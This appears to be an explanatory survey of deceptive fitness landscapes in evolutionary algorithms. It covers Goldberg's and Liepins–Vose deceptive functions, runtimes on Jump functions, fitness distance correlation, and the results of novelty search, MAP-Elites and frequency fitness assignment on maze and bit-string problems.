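# Deceptive fitness landscapes: when following the objective leads search away from the optimum

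## What makes a fitness landscape deceptive

A search problem is deceptive when the score that guides the search rewards steps leading away from the best solution. The term describes a scoring rule and the candidates it ranks, not lying by a person or an AI system. Researchers on genetic algorithms developed the idea in the 1980s and gave it a narrow mathematical definition. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) used a much broader definition to argue that following an ambitious objective can be a poor way to achieve it. Some problems are deceptive under only one of these definitions.

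An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidate solutions, usually random ones, and scores each with an objective function, also called a fitness function. Selection copies high-scoring candidates more often than low-scoring ones. Crossover cuts two of the copies at the same place and swaps the pieces. Mutation makes an occasional random change, and the cycle then repeats with the new population. In a genetic algorithm, the kind of evolutionary algorithm for which the theory of deception was developed, each candidate is typically a string of bits, and mutation flips a bit. *A genetic algorithm tutorial* (Whitley, 1994) puts the usual mutation rate below 1% per bit.

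In a fitness landscape, each candidate sits next to those one step away, and its score is its height. For bit strings, a step usually means flipping one bit, so the eight three-bit strings sit at the corners of a cube. A local optimum, or false peak, is a candidate that no single step improves, although a better one exists elsewhere.

Early theory focused more on schemas than on single strings. A schema is a pattern such as 1\*0, which matches both 100 and 110. On the cube, 0\*\* is a face and 00\* is an edge. Selection should multiply the number of strings matching a schema by the ratio of their average score to the population's average. In Whitley's worked example, 10 of 21 strings had a 1 in the third position, and their average score was 1.3 times the population's. The expected number after selection was therefore 13, and the actual number was 14. John Holland, who originated the genetic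 algorithm, added the building blocks hypothesis that crossover combines short, high-scoring schemas into longer ones that score better. In the schema sense, a problem is deceptive when the schemas with the higher average score do not contain the best solution.

### From Bethke to the minimal deceptive problem

The first deceptive functions came from a 1980 dissertation by A. D. Bethke, who used Walsh functions to study schemas. A Walsh function returns +1 if the number of 1s in a chosen set of positions is even and −1 if it is odd. Any scoring rule on bit strings is a weighted sum of Walsh functions. A schema's average score depends only on the weights of the Walsh functions whose sets lie within its fixed positions, because the +1s and −1s cancel for any set that includes an open position.

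Bethke used that cancellation to construct deceptive functions, and *Polynomials, Basis Sets, and Deceptiveness in Genetic Algorithms* (Liepins and Vose, 1991) describes his method. Every single position gets a positive weight, so short patterns of zeros score well. Every set of d + 1 positions, with d even, gets a negative weight large enough to make the string of all ones the best. The contributions of these larger sets cancel when averaged over a schema with d or fewer fixed positions, so the schema's score still favors zeros.

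David Goldberg later called such functions deceptive, and in 1987 he published the smallest example, the minimal deceptive problem, on two bits. To illustrate, let 11 score 1, 00 score 0.9, 01 score 0.5 and 10 score 0. Strings that begin with 0 average 0.7 and strings that begin with 1 average 0.5, although the best string begins with 1. The second bit isn't misleading, because strings that end in 1 average 0.75 and strings that end in 0 average 0.45. A two-bit function can't mislead on both positions. That would require 00 and 01 together to outscore 10 and 11, and 00 and 10 together to outscore 01 and 11. Adding the two inequalities shows that 00 would have to score higher than 11, which contradicts the assumption that 11 is best.

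*Inventory of the 12 007 Low-Dimensional Pseudo-Boolean Landscapes* (Liefooghe and Verel, 2026) gives the success rates of simple hill climbers on this problem. A climber that always moves to its best neighbor reaches 11 from three of the four starting strings and gets stuck if it starts at 00. A climber that accepts the first improvement it finds reaches 11 only half the time, because from 01 or 10 it may step onto either peak, 00 or 11.

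Even in the smallest case, a genetic algorithm can succeed despite misleading averages, depending on crossover and the starting mix. In a very large population without mutation, selection alone always makes 11 dominant because it has the highest fitness. Crossover can prevent this by turning an 11 and a 00 into a 10 and a 01. When nearly the whole population is 00, the share of 11 changes each generation by a factor of (1/0.9) × (1 − c), where c is the chance that a pair crosses over. So 11 spreads if c is below 0.1 and dies out if c is above 0.1. If 00 is less common at the start, 11 crosses with it less often and can survive a higher crossover rate.

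A landscape can also have misleading averages without a false peak. Let 01 score 0.9 and 00 score 0.5, with the other two scores unchanged. The pattern 0\* still averages 0.7 against 0.5 for 1\*, but every uphill path now ends at 11. This distinction matters when reading the literature, which uses "deceptive" loosely. Liefooghe and Verel, for instance, call any landscape with a false peak deceptive. Over 70% of the 11,991 distinct three-bit landscapes in their inventory meet that definition.

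### A function that misleads every partial comparison

With three bits, every partial comparison can lead away from the optimum. Goldberg constructed the first such "fully deceptive" function, and Liepins and Vose then found a formula for any string length above two. For three bits, their formula gives 000 a score of 5/6, strings with one 1 a score of 1/3, strings with two 1s a score of 0, and 111 a score of 1.

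Among patterns that fix one bit, the four strings in 0\*\* average 0.375 and the four in 1\*\* average 0.333. Among patterns that fix two bits, 00\* averages 0.583, 11\* averages 0.5, and 01\* and 10\* average 0.167 each. The function treats all positions alike, so the same averages hold for the other bits and pairs. Fixing bits to zero therefore gives the highest average whether one or two bits are fixed, even though 111 is the best string.

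The Walsh weights explain how this can happen. Each single position has a weight of 1/48, in favor of zeros. Each pair has a weight of 9/48, which rewards 00 and 11 equally. The set of all three positions has a weight of −7/48, which favors strings with an odd number of 1s, including 111. This last term averages to zero over any schema with an open position. Without the term, 000 would score 47/48 and 111 only 41/48.

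In *Multimodal Deceptive Functions*, Deb, Horn and Goldberg joined small deceptive functions like this one end to end to make larger test problems. Ten copies of the three-bit function, with their scores added, give a 30-bit problem with 1,024 peaks, only one of which is the best. A hill climber that tries bit flips in random order and takes the first improvement reaches 111 in any given block with probability 1/4, so it gets all ten blocks right about once in a million runs.

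Liepins and Vose also proved that a linear recoding of the bits turns the fully deceptive function into a fully easy one, in which every partial comparison favors the pattern containing the best string. For three bits, the old first bit is the parity of new bits 2 and 3 (1 if exactly one of them is 1, otherwise 0). The old second bit is the parity of new bits 1 and 3, and the old third bit is the parity of all three new bits.

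| New string | Old string | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 0.833 |
| 001 | 111 | 1 |
| 010 | 101 | 0 |
| 011 | 010 | 0.333 |
| 100 | 011 | 0 |
| 101 | 100 | 0.333 |
| 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 111 | 001 | 0.333 |

The eight solutions keep their scores, but the best one is now encoded as 001. Strings matching 0\*\* average 0.542, compared with 0.167 for 1\*\*, and strings matching \*\*1 average 0.5, compared with 0.208 for \*\*0. The old false peak used to differ from the best string in all three bits and now differs in only one.

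So deception is a property of a function and its representation together, not of the underlying problem. Recoding the problem could in principle remove the deception, but Forrest and Mitchell (1993) point out in *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* that finding the right recoding is usually intractable in practice.

### What a deceptive gap costs

Schema averages do not measure how long a search will take. To study that, theorists use a family of test functions called Jump_k. A string of n bits scores k plus its number of 1s, unless it is between 1 and k − 1 flips away from all ones. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (Lehre, 2026) gives a version in which strings in that gap score only their number of 0s. With n = 100 and k = 3, a string with 97 ones scores 100, one with 98 ones scores 2, one with 99 ones scores 1, and all ones scores 103. The strings closest to the optimum therefore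 have the lowest scores in the entire space.

The simplest evolutionary algorithm, the (1+1) EA, keeps one string, flips each bit with probability 1/n, and keeps the result if it scores at least as well. At the edge of the gap it has to flip all k remaining zeros, and nothing else, in a single step. *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021) gives the probability as

(1 − 1/n)^(n−k) × n^(−k),

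and the expected waiting time is one divided by that. For 100 bits this comes to about 27,000 steps for a gap of width 2, 2.65 million for width 3 and 262 million for width 4. Without the gap the same algorithm needs on the order of n log n steps, which at this size means hundreds or low thousands.

A bigger population does not help by itself. *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020) reports that the standard mutation-based algorithms need at least on the order of n^k steps whatever their population size, though crossover and some other techniques reduce that number. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) notes that a local search that flips one bit at a time never crosses the fitness valley. The same paper describes the needle-in-a-haystack function, where every string except the best has the same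 score. Nothing beats exhaustive search there because the scores give the search no information, but they don't mislead it either.

Deception also depends on how the algorithm uses the score. *On the Easiest and Hardest Fitness Functions* (He, Chen and Yao, 2012) proves that, among functions with the same best solutions, deceptive functions are the hardest for a (1+1) algorithm and functions with a single peak are the easiest. It also shows that the easiest function for one algorithm can be the hardest for another.

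In one example from Lehre's paper, the task is to choose as many points as possible on a ring without choosing two neighbors. The score counts the chosen points and adds a large bonus if no two are adjacent. A random choice almost always contains neighbors, so it gets no bonus, and from there adding more points raises the score until the whole ring is full, far from any valid answer. The (1+1) EA follows these increases and needs exponential time. An algorithm that a Claude model designed, with a computer-checked proof of its running time, needs on the order of n² queries to the same function. It avoids the trap by selecting two points at a time and using the score only to learn whether they are neighbors, then works out the answer from the adjacencies it has found.

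### Does deception explain difficulty?

By the early 1990s, deception had become the main theoretical explanation for why genetic algorithms fail. Das and Whitley (1991) stated the strong version in their title, *The Only Challenging Problems Are Deceptive*. If no partial comparison misleads, then the value that scores better on average at each position is the one in the best string, so a searcher can find that string bit by bit from averages over random samples. Whitley and two colleagues proved a related result in *Gray Box Optimization for Mk Landscapes (NK Landscapes and MAX-kSAT)* (2016). An optimizer that can see the small subfunctions that make up the score can compute schema averages efficiently and use them to solve non-deceptive problems.

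The weak point is the assumption that schema averages differ. Forrest and Mitchell examined a set of functions from Reiko Tanese's 1989 dissertation for which many of these averages are the same. Each function was a sum of 32 Walsh terms on 32-bit strings, and in the experiments that Forrest and Mitchell repeated, every term involved eight positions. All schemata with fewer than eight fixed bits therefore have the same average, which gives the search no information, either correct or misleading. In 20 runs with a population of 256, the genetic algorithm never found the best string and reached on average 88% of the top score. Plain hill climbing never found it either but reached 95%.

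Forrest and Mitchell proved that these functions cannot be fully deceptive, because every comparison has at least one winner that contains the best string. They traced most of the difficulty to overlap between terms. Each of the 32 terms covers eight of the 32 bits, so an average bit belongs to eight terms, and a flip that fixes one term tends to break others. When they lengthened the strings to 128 bits, an average bit belonged to two terms, and the genetic algorithm found the best string in nearly every run. The original functions arguably meet one published definition of "GA-easy".

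They added other causes of failure, such as sampling error and a large number of local optima, and noted that genetic algorithms easily solve problems that are only slightly deceptive. This seems to refute the strong claim in Das and Whitley's title that only deceptive problems are challenging. Deception is one of several sources of difficulty, and the title is true only if "deceptive" is broadened to include the others.

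Grefenstette (1992), in *Deception Considered Harmful*, objected that schema averages give equal weight to all possible strings, whereas a genetic algorithm evaluates just its current population, which is a random sample only in the first generation. Suppose selection has left a population of one 111, one 001 and one 010 on the Liepins–Vose function. Then 1\*\* averages 1 and 0\*\* averages 1/3, so 1\*\* has the higher average, reversing the "fully deceptive" comparison even though the function is unchanged.

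Jones and Forrest, in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, left schemas out altogether. Their 1995 proposal treats the score as a heuristic estimate of how close the goal is and asks how good an estimate it is. The measure is the ordinary correlation between the score f and the distance d to the nearest best solution:

r = cov(f, d) / (σ_f σ_d).

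When higher scores are better, an ideal function has r = −1. *Deceptiveness and Neutrality* (2009) states the usual convention, which classes a problem as misleading if r is 0.15 or more, easy if r is −0.15 or less, and hard if r is in between. Jones and Forrest reported that the measure correctly rated easy deceptive problems as easy and difficult non-deceptive problems as difficult, which the schema definition had failed to do.

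Fitness distance correlation can also misjudge difficulty. It rates the three-bit Liepins–Vose function as hard but not misleading (r = 0.10), although every partial comparison in that function misleads. It gives Jump_3 on 100 bits a value of almost exactly −1, the rating for the easiest functions, because the gap holds only 5,050 of about 10^30 strings and has no visible effect on the correlation. The (1+1) EA still needs millions of steps on that function. *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis* (Altenberg, 1997) presents the opposite case, a function that is easy for a genetic algorithm although its scores show no relationship to distance from the best string.

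A more basic limitation, as *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007) points out, is that computing the correlation requires knowing the best solution, so it can't predict anything about an unsolved problem. Researchers still use it, however. *A Flexible and Generic Approach for Explainable Landscape Analysis* (2026) substitutes the best solution in the data, and on a test problem built to be deceptive it finds that scores get worse as solutions get closer to that point. On a real problem, the best solution found so far may itself be a false peak, and then a reassuring correlation would only show that the landscape leads to that peak.

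### The broad definition

Lehman and Stanley set these measures aside. They call a problem deceptive if a sensible evolutionary algorithm that follows the score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. They describe this definition as intuitive and acknowledge that it differs from Goldberg's. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around the fingers when one pulls. To escape, one must first push the fingers further in, which would worsen a score based on "distance from freedom". The push is a stepping stone, an intermediate solution that can lead to the goal whether or not it scores well. On this view, the usual fault in an objective function is that it doesn't reward the stepping stones.

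Lehman and Stanley's definition applies to robots and other problems where nobody can compute a schema average, but it comes close to classifying any failed search as deceived. It includes the needle in the haystack, where the score gives the search no guidance, and Tanese's functions, where the difficulty comes from overlap. If "deceptive" just means that the search failed, then deception cannot explain why it failed. Lehman and Stanley partly anticipate this. They grant that representation, parameters and search operators all affect the outcome, and they add that a deceptive objective function actively points the wrong way, which is a stronger condition than their definition states.

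The stronger condition can at least be tested by changing only what the search rewards, while keeping the representation, the mutation operator and the number of evaluations fixed. If the search then reaches a goal that it kept missing when it followed the score, the score caused the earlier failures. Lehman and Stanley made this comparison with simulated robots in a maze.

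## Novelty search: rewarding new behavior instead of progress

Novelty search is an evolutionary method that rewards candidates for behaving unlike earlier ones and ignores how close they come to the goal. Lehman and Stanley introduced it in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). They reasoned that if an objective function fails to reward the stepping stones to the goal, and nobody knows in advance what they are, rewarding anything new may help. They illustrate this with a maze. The first robots drive into a wall and stop. A robot that hits a different wall earns a reward, even if it ends up farther from the goal. Once there are no new walls to hit, a robot has to avoid the walls to do anything new, and eventually one gets through the maze.

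### How the algorithm works

The method takes an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and replaces the fitness function with a novelty score. In outline:

1. Run each candidate and record what it did as a list of numbers, the behavior characterization. For a maze robot, this can be the coordinates of the place where it stopped.
2. Compare that behavior with the behaviors in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates. The novelty score is the average distance to the k nearest ones: ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)], where μᵢ is the i-th nearest behavior to x. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15.
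3. Add the candidate to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
4. Breed new candidates from those with the highest scores.
5. Stop if a candidate has reached the goal. The goal has no other role.

Suppose k is 3 and the distance is squared, as it was in the maze experiments. A robot whose nearest neighbors stopped 1, 1 and 2 units away scores (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. A robot whose nearest neighbors stopped 10, 10 and 20 units away scores 200, regardless of where the goal is. If its offspring stop near the same spot, the score for stopping there falls, so a dead end can't hold the population for long.

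Without an archive to record past behaviors, a population could leave a region and later be rewarded for novelty when it returned. Drawing on earlier attempts to do without an archive, Salehi and colleagues (2021) conclude that using one makes novelty scores more reliable and exploration more even. In one of Lehman and Stanley's mazes, an archive limited to 250 entries worked about as well as an unlimited one.

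Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why novelty search differs from exhaustive search, which tries every possible candidate and would take far too long. The first is that many genomes produce the same behavior. Countless neural networks drive a robot into the same corner, for example, and after a few have done so, the rest receive almost no reward. Walls and physics also limit what a robot can do. The second reason is specific to NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), the method they used to evolve the networks. NEAT starts with small networks and gradually adds nodes and connections, so the search tends to reach simple behaviors before complicated ones.

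### The maze experiments

In their 2011 experiments, Lehman and Stanley evolved networks to steer a simulated robot through two mazes. The robot has six sensors that measure the distance to obstacles and four that show roughly which way the goal lies. Both mazes have dead ends that lead close to the goal. In the fitness-based search, a network's score was a constant minus the robot's final straight-line distance from the goal. Novelty search defined a robot's behavior as its final position. A third version assigned scores at random. NEAT's settings were the same throughout, and each method had 40 runs of up to 250,000 evaluations, each a single robot's attempt at the maze.

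On the medium maze, novelty search and fitness-based search both succeeded in every run, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and fitness-based search needed 56,334. Random selection succeeded in 21 runs. In the hard maze, the robot must pass through areas with much lower fitness to reach the goal. Novelty search solved it in 39 runs, fitness-based search in 3, and random selection in 4.

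Only the reward differed between the methods, so the fitness score caused the failures on the hard maze. NEAT already protects unusual networks from competition, so a lack of genetic variety doesn't explain the failures.

Straight-line distance is a poor measure of progress in a maze. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, tried a better one that rewarded robots for passing waypoints along the correct route. On the hard maze this took 26,954 evaluations on average, against 33,320 for novelty search with the same settings. The original problem was therefore with one way of scoring progress, and it doesn't show that the goal itself was a bad guide. Novelty search did roughly as well as a score designed by people who knew the route, which is impressive, but it is much less useful when somebody has that knowledge.

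Lehman and Stanley describe a 2009 replication by Jean-Baptiste Mouret, who used a different evolutionary algorithm without NEAT's protection for unusual networks. Novelty alone found solutions fastest, while novelty combined with fitness found more exact ones. Mouret's algorithm started from randomly structured networks instead of minimal ones, so novelty search can probably work without NEAT's progression from simple to complex networks, at least in this maze.

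The advantage of novelty search depends partly on the maze. Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017), in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, generated 60 mazes at random and ran each method 50 times on each maze. Novelty search had more successes than fitness in 40% of the mazes and fewer in 15%, and the two tied in the rest. This advantage is much smaller than 39 runs against 3. The mazes in which fitness failed most often were also the hardest for novelty search, so they were probably difficult for reasons besides misleading scores.

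### The walking robot

Lehman and Stanley's second experiment used a simulated two-legged robot whose network could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground. The goal was to get as far as possible in 15 seconds, and fitness was the squared distance from the start. Novelty search characterized behavior by the robot's position at every second of the run, because two different gaits can end in the same place.

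Over 50 runs of each method, the robots produced by novelty search traveled 4.04 meters on average, and those produced by fitness-based search traveled 2.88 meters. The best distances were 13.7 meters for novelty search and 6.8 meters for fitness. More than 40% of the fitness runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, while 80% of the novelty runs found a repeating stride. This fits the idea of deception, since an early attempt at a stride usually ends in a fall and scores worse than a good lunge.

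The comparison is less clean than the one in the maze. Novelty search used information about the robot's movement over time, and the fitness function did not. Lehman and Stanley argue that building this information into the fitness function would have favored a particular style of walking. Novelty search also partly rewarded distance, since a robot that walks farther than any before it has done something new. The average result was still a poor walker, covering about 27 centimeters per second.

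### When novelty search fails

Novelty search mostly failed on the same hard maze when Lehman and Stanley removed two of its outer walls. It succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and fitness-based search in 2, a difference small enough to be chance. Once a robot can leave the maze, its offspring can score as novel by heading into the open at slightly different angles, without being able to get through the passages inside. The walking robot also had open ground around it, but its goal was to travel far.

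In another test they kept the walls and described each robot's behavior only by its fitness value. Novelty search then solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, down from 39 when it used the robot's final position but still more than the 3 from rewarding fitness directly. Under this description, all robots that stop at the same distance from the goal count as identical. If many robots have stopped in a dead end, a robot at the same distance on the correct route no longer counts as new, and the search may drop it.

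Novelty search can work even when it treats different behaviors as the same. Lehman and Stanley laid a grid over the maze and gave all robots that stopped in the same square the same description. This made little difference until the grid became very coarse. With only 16 squares, the search needed 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times the usual number, but it still solved a maze that fitness-based search almost never solved. Novelty search was also not significantly slower with a much more detailed description, which used 400 numbers to record the robot's position 200 times per run.

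Which behaviors the description treats as the same matters more than how many it can distinguish. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011) makes this more precise with descendant fitness probability, the probability that a genome's descendant will have a certain fitness after a certain number of generations of mutation. If two genomes have the same probabilities, the description should treat them as the same, because exploring both is redundant. Treating genomes with very different probabilities as the same can make the search overlook the more promising one.

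Their example is a four-by-four grid of genomes with the best one in the top right corner, where mutation moves to an adjacent square. The top left and bottom right corners are equally far from the best genome and have the same prospects, so a search loses nothing by merging them. The bottom left corner and the square next to it have different prospects, so merging them could help or hurt the search. Experiments on artificial problems and mazes supported this account. Nobody can use it to choose a description for a real problem, however, because calculating the probabilities requires knowing the fitness of every genome, and anyone who knew that would not need to search.

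These results suggest that novelty search needs a bounded behavior space, or at least one without a large region of easy but useless variety. Lehman and Stanley expect difficulties in pattern classification, for example, where no walls or physics restrict what a candidate can do. Novelty search also needs a description of behavior that distinguishes stepping stones from dead ends.

### Sampling behaviors evenly

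Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) help explain the first requirement in *Novelty Search: a Theoretical Perspective*. They argue that in the long run novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the behavior space. An algorithm can't sample that space directly. It can pick genomes at random, but these tend to produce the same few behaviors. Novelty search gradually corrects for this by favoring behaviors that are still rare.

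If the model is right, the chance of hitting the goal depends on how much of the behavior space the goal occupies. The hard maze measures 200 by 200 units, and a robot succeeds if it stops within 5 units of the goal. Ignoring the walls, that is about 1/500 of the area, so uniform sampling would find the goal in roughly 500 tries. Lehman and Stanley's successful runs took 35,109 evaluations on average. By this rough estimate, most of those evaluations went into evolving networks that could reach the distant parts of the maze, and comparatively few into finding the goal among the reachable places. Removing the outer walls makes the goal a much smaller share of the reachable area, so uniform coverage becomes a bad strategy.

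*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues, 2020) adds a reason why the search gets better at producing new behavior over time. If a genome's offspring behave very differently from it and from each other, they are more likely to be novel and therefore to reproduce. Selection therefore favors genomes whose behavior changes easily under mutation, even when the behavior space is bounded.

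### Does the behavior description give away the goal?

The experimenters described each robot by where it stopped in the maze. Since the goal is also a place in the maze, one could object that this description already gave the search information about what mattered.

Lehman and Stanley reply that the novelty score contains no information about where the goal is. A robot that never leaves the start can score as well as one that reaches the goal, if both are equally unusual. They also point out that the fitness function used the same final position, so novelty search had no advantage in information. Their test with 400 numbers gives some further support by showing that the description doesn't have to single out the final position. But all 400 numbers are still position coordinates, and the last two give the final position.

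In their 2008 paper, Lehman and Stanley wrote that the novelty measure has to fit the domain, just as a fitness function does, and that they did not mean to imply that novelty search was easier to set up. Kistemaker and Whiteson explained how the two differ: the designer of a novelty measure has to know which features of behavior affect fitness, but not how they affect it. In the maze, the designer has to know that position matters, but not which positions lead to the goal.

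This seems to me too generous in one respect.

Knowing which features of behavior matter takes some knowledge of the goal, and Lehman and Stanley advise lumping together any aspects of behavior that are unrelated to the objective. *Agent Spaces* (2021) argues that the exploration, the diversity and the final reward all depend on the practitioner's beliefs, because a person chooses the behavior function. This objection is partly right, but choosing the function takes much less knowledge than knowing the route to the goal. One response is to have the computer learn the description of behavior, rather than have a person design it, as in *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021).

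### Later variants

Lehman and Stanley proposed minimal-criteria novelty search in 2010 to deal with behavior spaces that are too large. As Kistemaker and Whiteson describe it, a candidate that fails a minimum standard gets a novelty score of zero. In the maze without outer walls, a natural standard would be that the robot has to stay inside. Such a standard can speed up the search, but if it ruled out a necessary stepping stone, it would mislead the search just as a bad fitness function does. The search also has no guidance until some candidate meets the standard, because all of them score zero.

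Woolley and Stanley's program lets a user guide the search. It shows the paths of 12 robots at a time. The user picks the promising ones and then chooses between ordinary breeding, a short novelty search and a fitness-based search, each starting from the selected robots. Six people with experience of evolutionary algorithms solved the hard maze 30 times in total. They needed an average of 7,481 evaluations per solution, less than a quarter of what novelty search needed alone. They made about 32 choices each time and asked for novelty search 59% of the time.

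The users had the advantage of seeing the whole maze, but the waypoint score also used knowledge of the route, and it needed more than three times as many evaluations. Woolley and Stanley suggest that people notice things that are hard to write into a score, such as a robot that takes the right path but makes needless loops. The users knew the goal, so the result is weak evidence for ignoring it. It does suggest that novelty search is good at producing stepping stones for someone else to choose from.

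Surprise search, the method that Gravina and colleagues introduced, rewards candidates for differing from what the search was expected to do next. In the maze, the algorithm groups the robots' final positions into clusters, tracks how each cluster moved over the last two generations, and projects that movement one generation ahead. Robots score well if they stop far from the predicted positions. The researchers designed two mazes with longer routes than the hard one and ran each method 100 times:

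| Maze | Surprise search | Novelty search | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 99 | 85 | 0 |
| Extremely hard | 67 | 48 | 0 |

Novelty search thus fails about half the time on the longest route, even with k tuned for that maze. Gravina and colleagues report that the difference may arise because surprise search can revisit places with more capable networks, while novelty search penalizes going back, but they had not tested this. Surprise search had more successes than novelty search on 40% of the 60 random mazes and fewer on 8%.

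By 2026, ordinary novelty search had become a baseline for newer methods. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* and still include deceptive mazes among their tests. Their method searches on two related tasks at once, pushing new candidates away from regions that either search has recently explored and trying some candidates from one task on the other. On artificial test problems, it collected an average of 1,283 to 1,355 distinct solutions per task, compared with 1,120 to 1,140 for ordinary novelty search. Sharing candidates without pushing them away from explored regions produced 617 to 1,042 solutions, fewer than not sharing at all. These figures measure variety, not success at reaching a goal.

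Liu and colleagues also consider discarding the objective completely to be restrictive in practice. Two candidates can have the same behavior description but perform very differently, and novelty search does not favor the better one. It also does not aim to improve a solution after finding it, a limitation that Lehman and Stanley acknowledged in 2011. They suggested refining the most promising results with an objective-based search, or rewarding novelty and fitness at the same time.

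## Methods that keep the objective but follow it less strictly

Quality-diversity search looks for the best candidate of each kind instead of one overall best. Candidates still compete on the objective, but only with similar candidates. Lehman and Stanley published an early version in 2011 that rewarded simulated creatures both for being novel and for outscoring the creatures that behaved most like them. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced a simpler method, MAP-Elites, which became the most popular form of quality-diversity search.

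### MAP-Elites

The user chooses a behavior characterization and divides the space of possible behaviors into cells. For a walking robot, the cells might reflect how much of the time each leg touches the ground. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Generate some random candidates, score them, and put each one in the cell that matches its behavior.
2. Pick one of the stored candidates at random, regardless of its score.
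3. Mutate a copy of it, and measure the copy's score and behavior.
4. If the matching cell is empty, store the copy there. If the cell already has a holder, replace it only if the copy scores higher.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The three-bit Liepins–Vose function, in which every partial comparison favors zeros, shows what this changes. Let a string's behavior be its number of 1s, which gives a row of four cells:

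| Number of 1s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.833 | 0.333 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the search has found only 000. A mutation to 001 lowers the score, but the search keeps 001 because its cell is empty. A copy of 001 may later mutate into 011, which has the lowest possible score but is kept for the same reason. Flipping the remaining 0 in 011 then produces 111. A score-only algorithm holding four copies of 000 would reject both 001 and 011, so it could reach 111 only by flipping all three bits at once.

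The difference is much larger on longer strings. In *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, Bossek and Sudholt (2023) give MAP-Elites one cell for each possible number of 1s. They prove it finds the best string of n bits in expected time of order n² log n on every function that depends only on the number of 1s. These include Jump_k with a gap of any width and trap functions, whose score rises steadily toward the string farthest from the best one. For 100 bits, the formula in their proof gives at most about 283,000 expected steps. The (1+1) EA needs 262 million steps for a gap of width 4 and on the order of 10^200 for a trap.

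The score plays no part in this result because all strings in a cell have the same score. MAP-Elites finds the best string by filling every cell. This is fast because neighboring cells are one bit flip apart. If each cell instead covers k different numbers of 1s, for a fixed k of 2 or more, filling them all can take on the order of n^(k+1) steps, even on OneMax, an easy function that counts the 1s.

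Bossek and Sudholt also point out that their proof fails if 0 and 1 swap meanings at some positions. The cells then mix strings with different scores. MAP-Elites removes competition between cells, but a stepping stone may still have to compete with a false peak inside its own cell. The middle cell alone holds roughly 2^n/√n strings, and a function that is deceptive within that cell can take exponential time to optimize.

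### A proof that cells can help

*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) compares MAP-Elites with a score-only evolutionary algorithm on two classes of NP-hard problems, which have no known polynomial-time method for finding the exact optimum. Both algorithms use the same mutation, and the score-only algorithm keeps as many candidates as MAP-Elites has cells. They differ only in how a new candidate competes for a place. In MAP-Elites it competes with the current holder of one cell, and in the score-only algorithm it competes with the whole population.

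In one class of problems, the task is to choose at most k of n items to maximize a value with roughly diminishing returns, so an item usually adds less to a larger set. MAP-Elites reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value in expected time of order n²(log n + k), where γ is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the value follows diminishing returns. When γ = 1, the guarantee is about 63%, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more.

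The other class is set cover, where each set has a weight and the task is to find the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that together contain all m elements. MAP-Elites finds a collection whose weight is at most ln m + 1 times the minimum, which is the best possible up to a constant factor unless P = NP. On some instances of each problem, the score-only algorithm needs exponential expected time to get past a poor solution. That solution has about half the best value in the first class and 2^(m+1)/m times the minimum weight in set cover.

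A small version of their set cover instance shows why. One set contains all ten elements and costs 2,048. Ten other sets contain one element each and cost 1, so the cheapest cover costs 10. The score penalizes missing elements so heavily that every incomplete cover ranks below the expensive set. Once the population consists of copies of that set, the only improvement is to drop it and add all ten small sets in one mutation, which has a probability of about 1 in 285 billion. MAP-Elites has a separate cell for each number of elements covered, so it can keep incomplete covers and add the small sets one at a time. The tenth completes a cover that replaces the expensive set.

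The proof assumes cells that suit the problem, with one for each number of chosen items in the first class and one for each number of covered elements in set cover. With these cells, MAP-Elites can start from the empty solution and imitate the greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the item with the best immediate return. Each addition leads to a new cell, so the new solution doesn't have to outscore the previous one. However, the greedy algorithm already has the same guarantees, and it follows the objective at every step. In these problems, the score is useful for choosing the next item but not for comparing solutions of different sizes or coverage.

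The exponential times are averages, and they don't all reflect deception. Qian and colleagues derive them from a chain of events that fills the population with copies of a false peak. This chain is exponentially unlikely, but the wait afterwards is long enough to dominate the average. On their instance of the first problem, a typical run of the score-only algorithm would instead get stuck among sets over the size limit, which all score −1. A random starting set contains about half of the items, and the limit is about a third. The equal scores don't guide the algorithm towards smaller sets, whereas MAP-Elites gradually reaches them by filling empty cells.

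### Preferring rare scores

Frequency fitness assignment keeps the objective function but ignores whether a score is high or low. It counts how often the search has encountered each score and favors solutions with the rarest scores. *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (Weise, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares the simplest version with more elaborate ones. In the simplest version, the algorithm mutates its current string to make a new one, then adds one to the counts for both strings' scores. It moves to the new string if the new score's count is no higher than the old one's. It also records the best string found so far, but this doesn't affect the search.

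Relabeling the scores leaves all the counts unchanged as long as no two scores get the same label, so the algorithm behaves identically on the original and relabeled functions. Trap and Jump functions are relabelings of OneMax, so they are exactly as hard for this algorithm as OneMax is. In the experiments, its average running time on them appeared to grow polynomially, whereas the (1+1) EA needs exponential time on traps.

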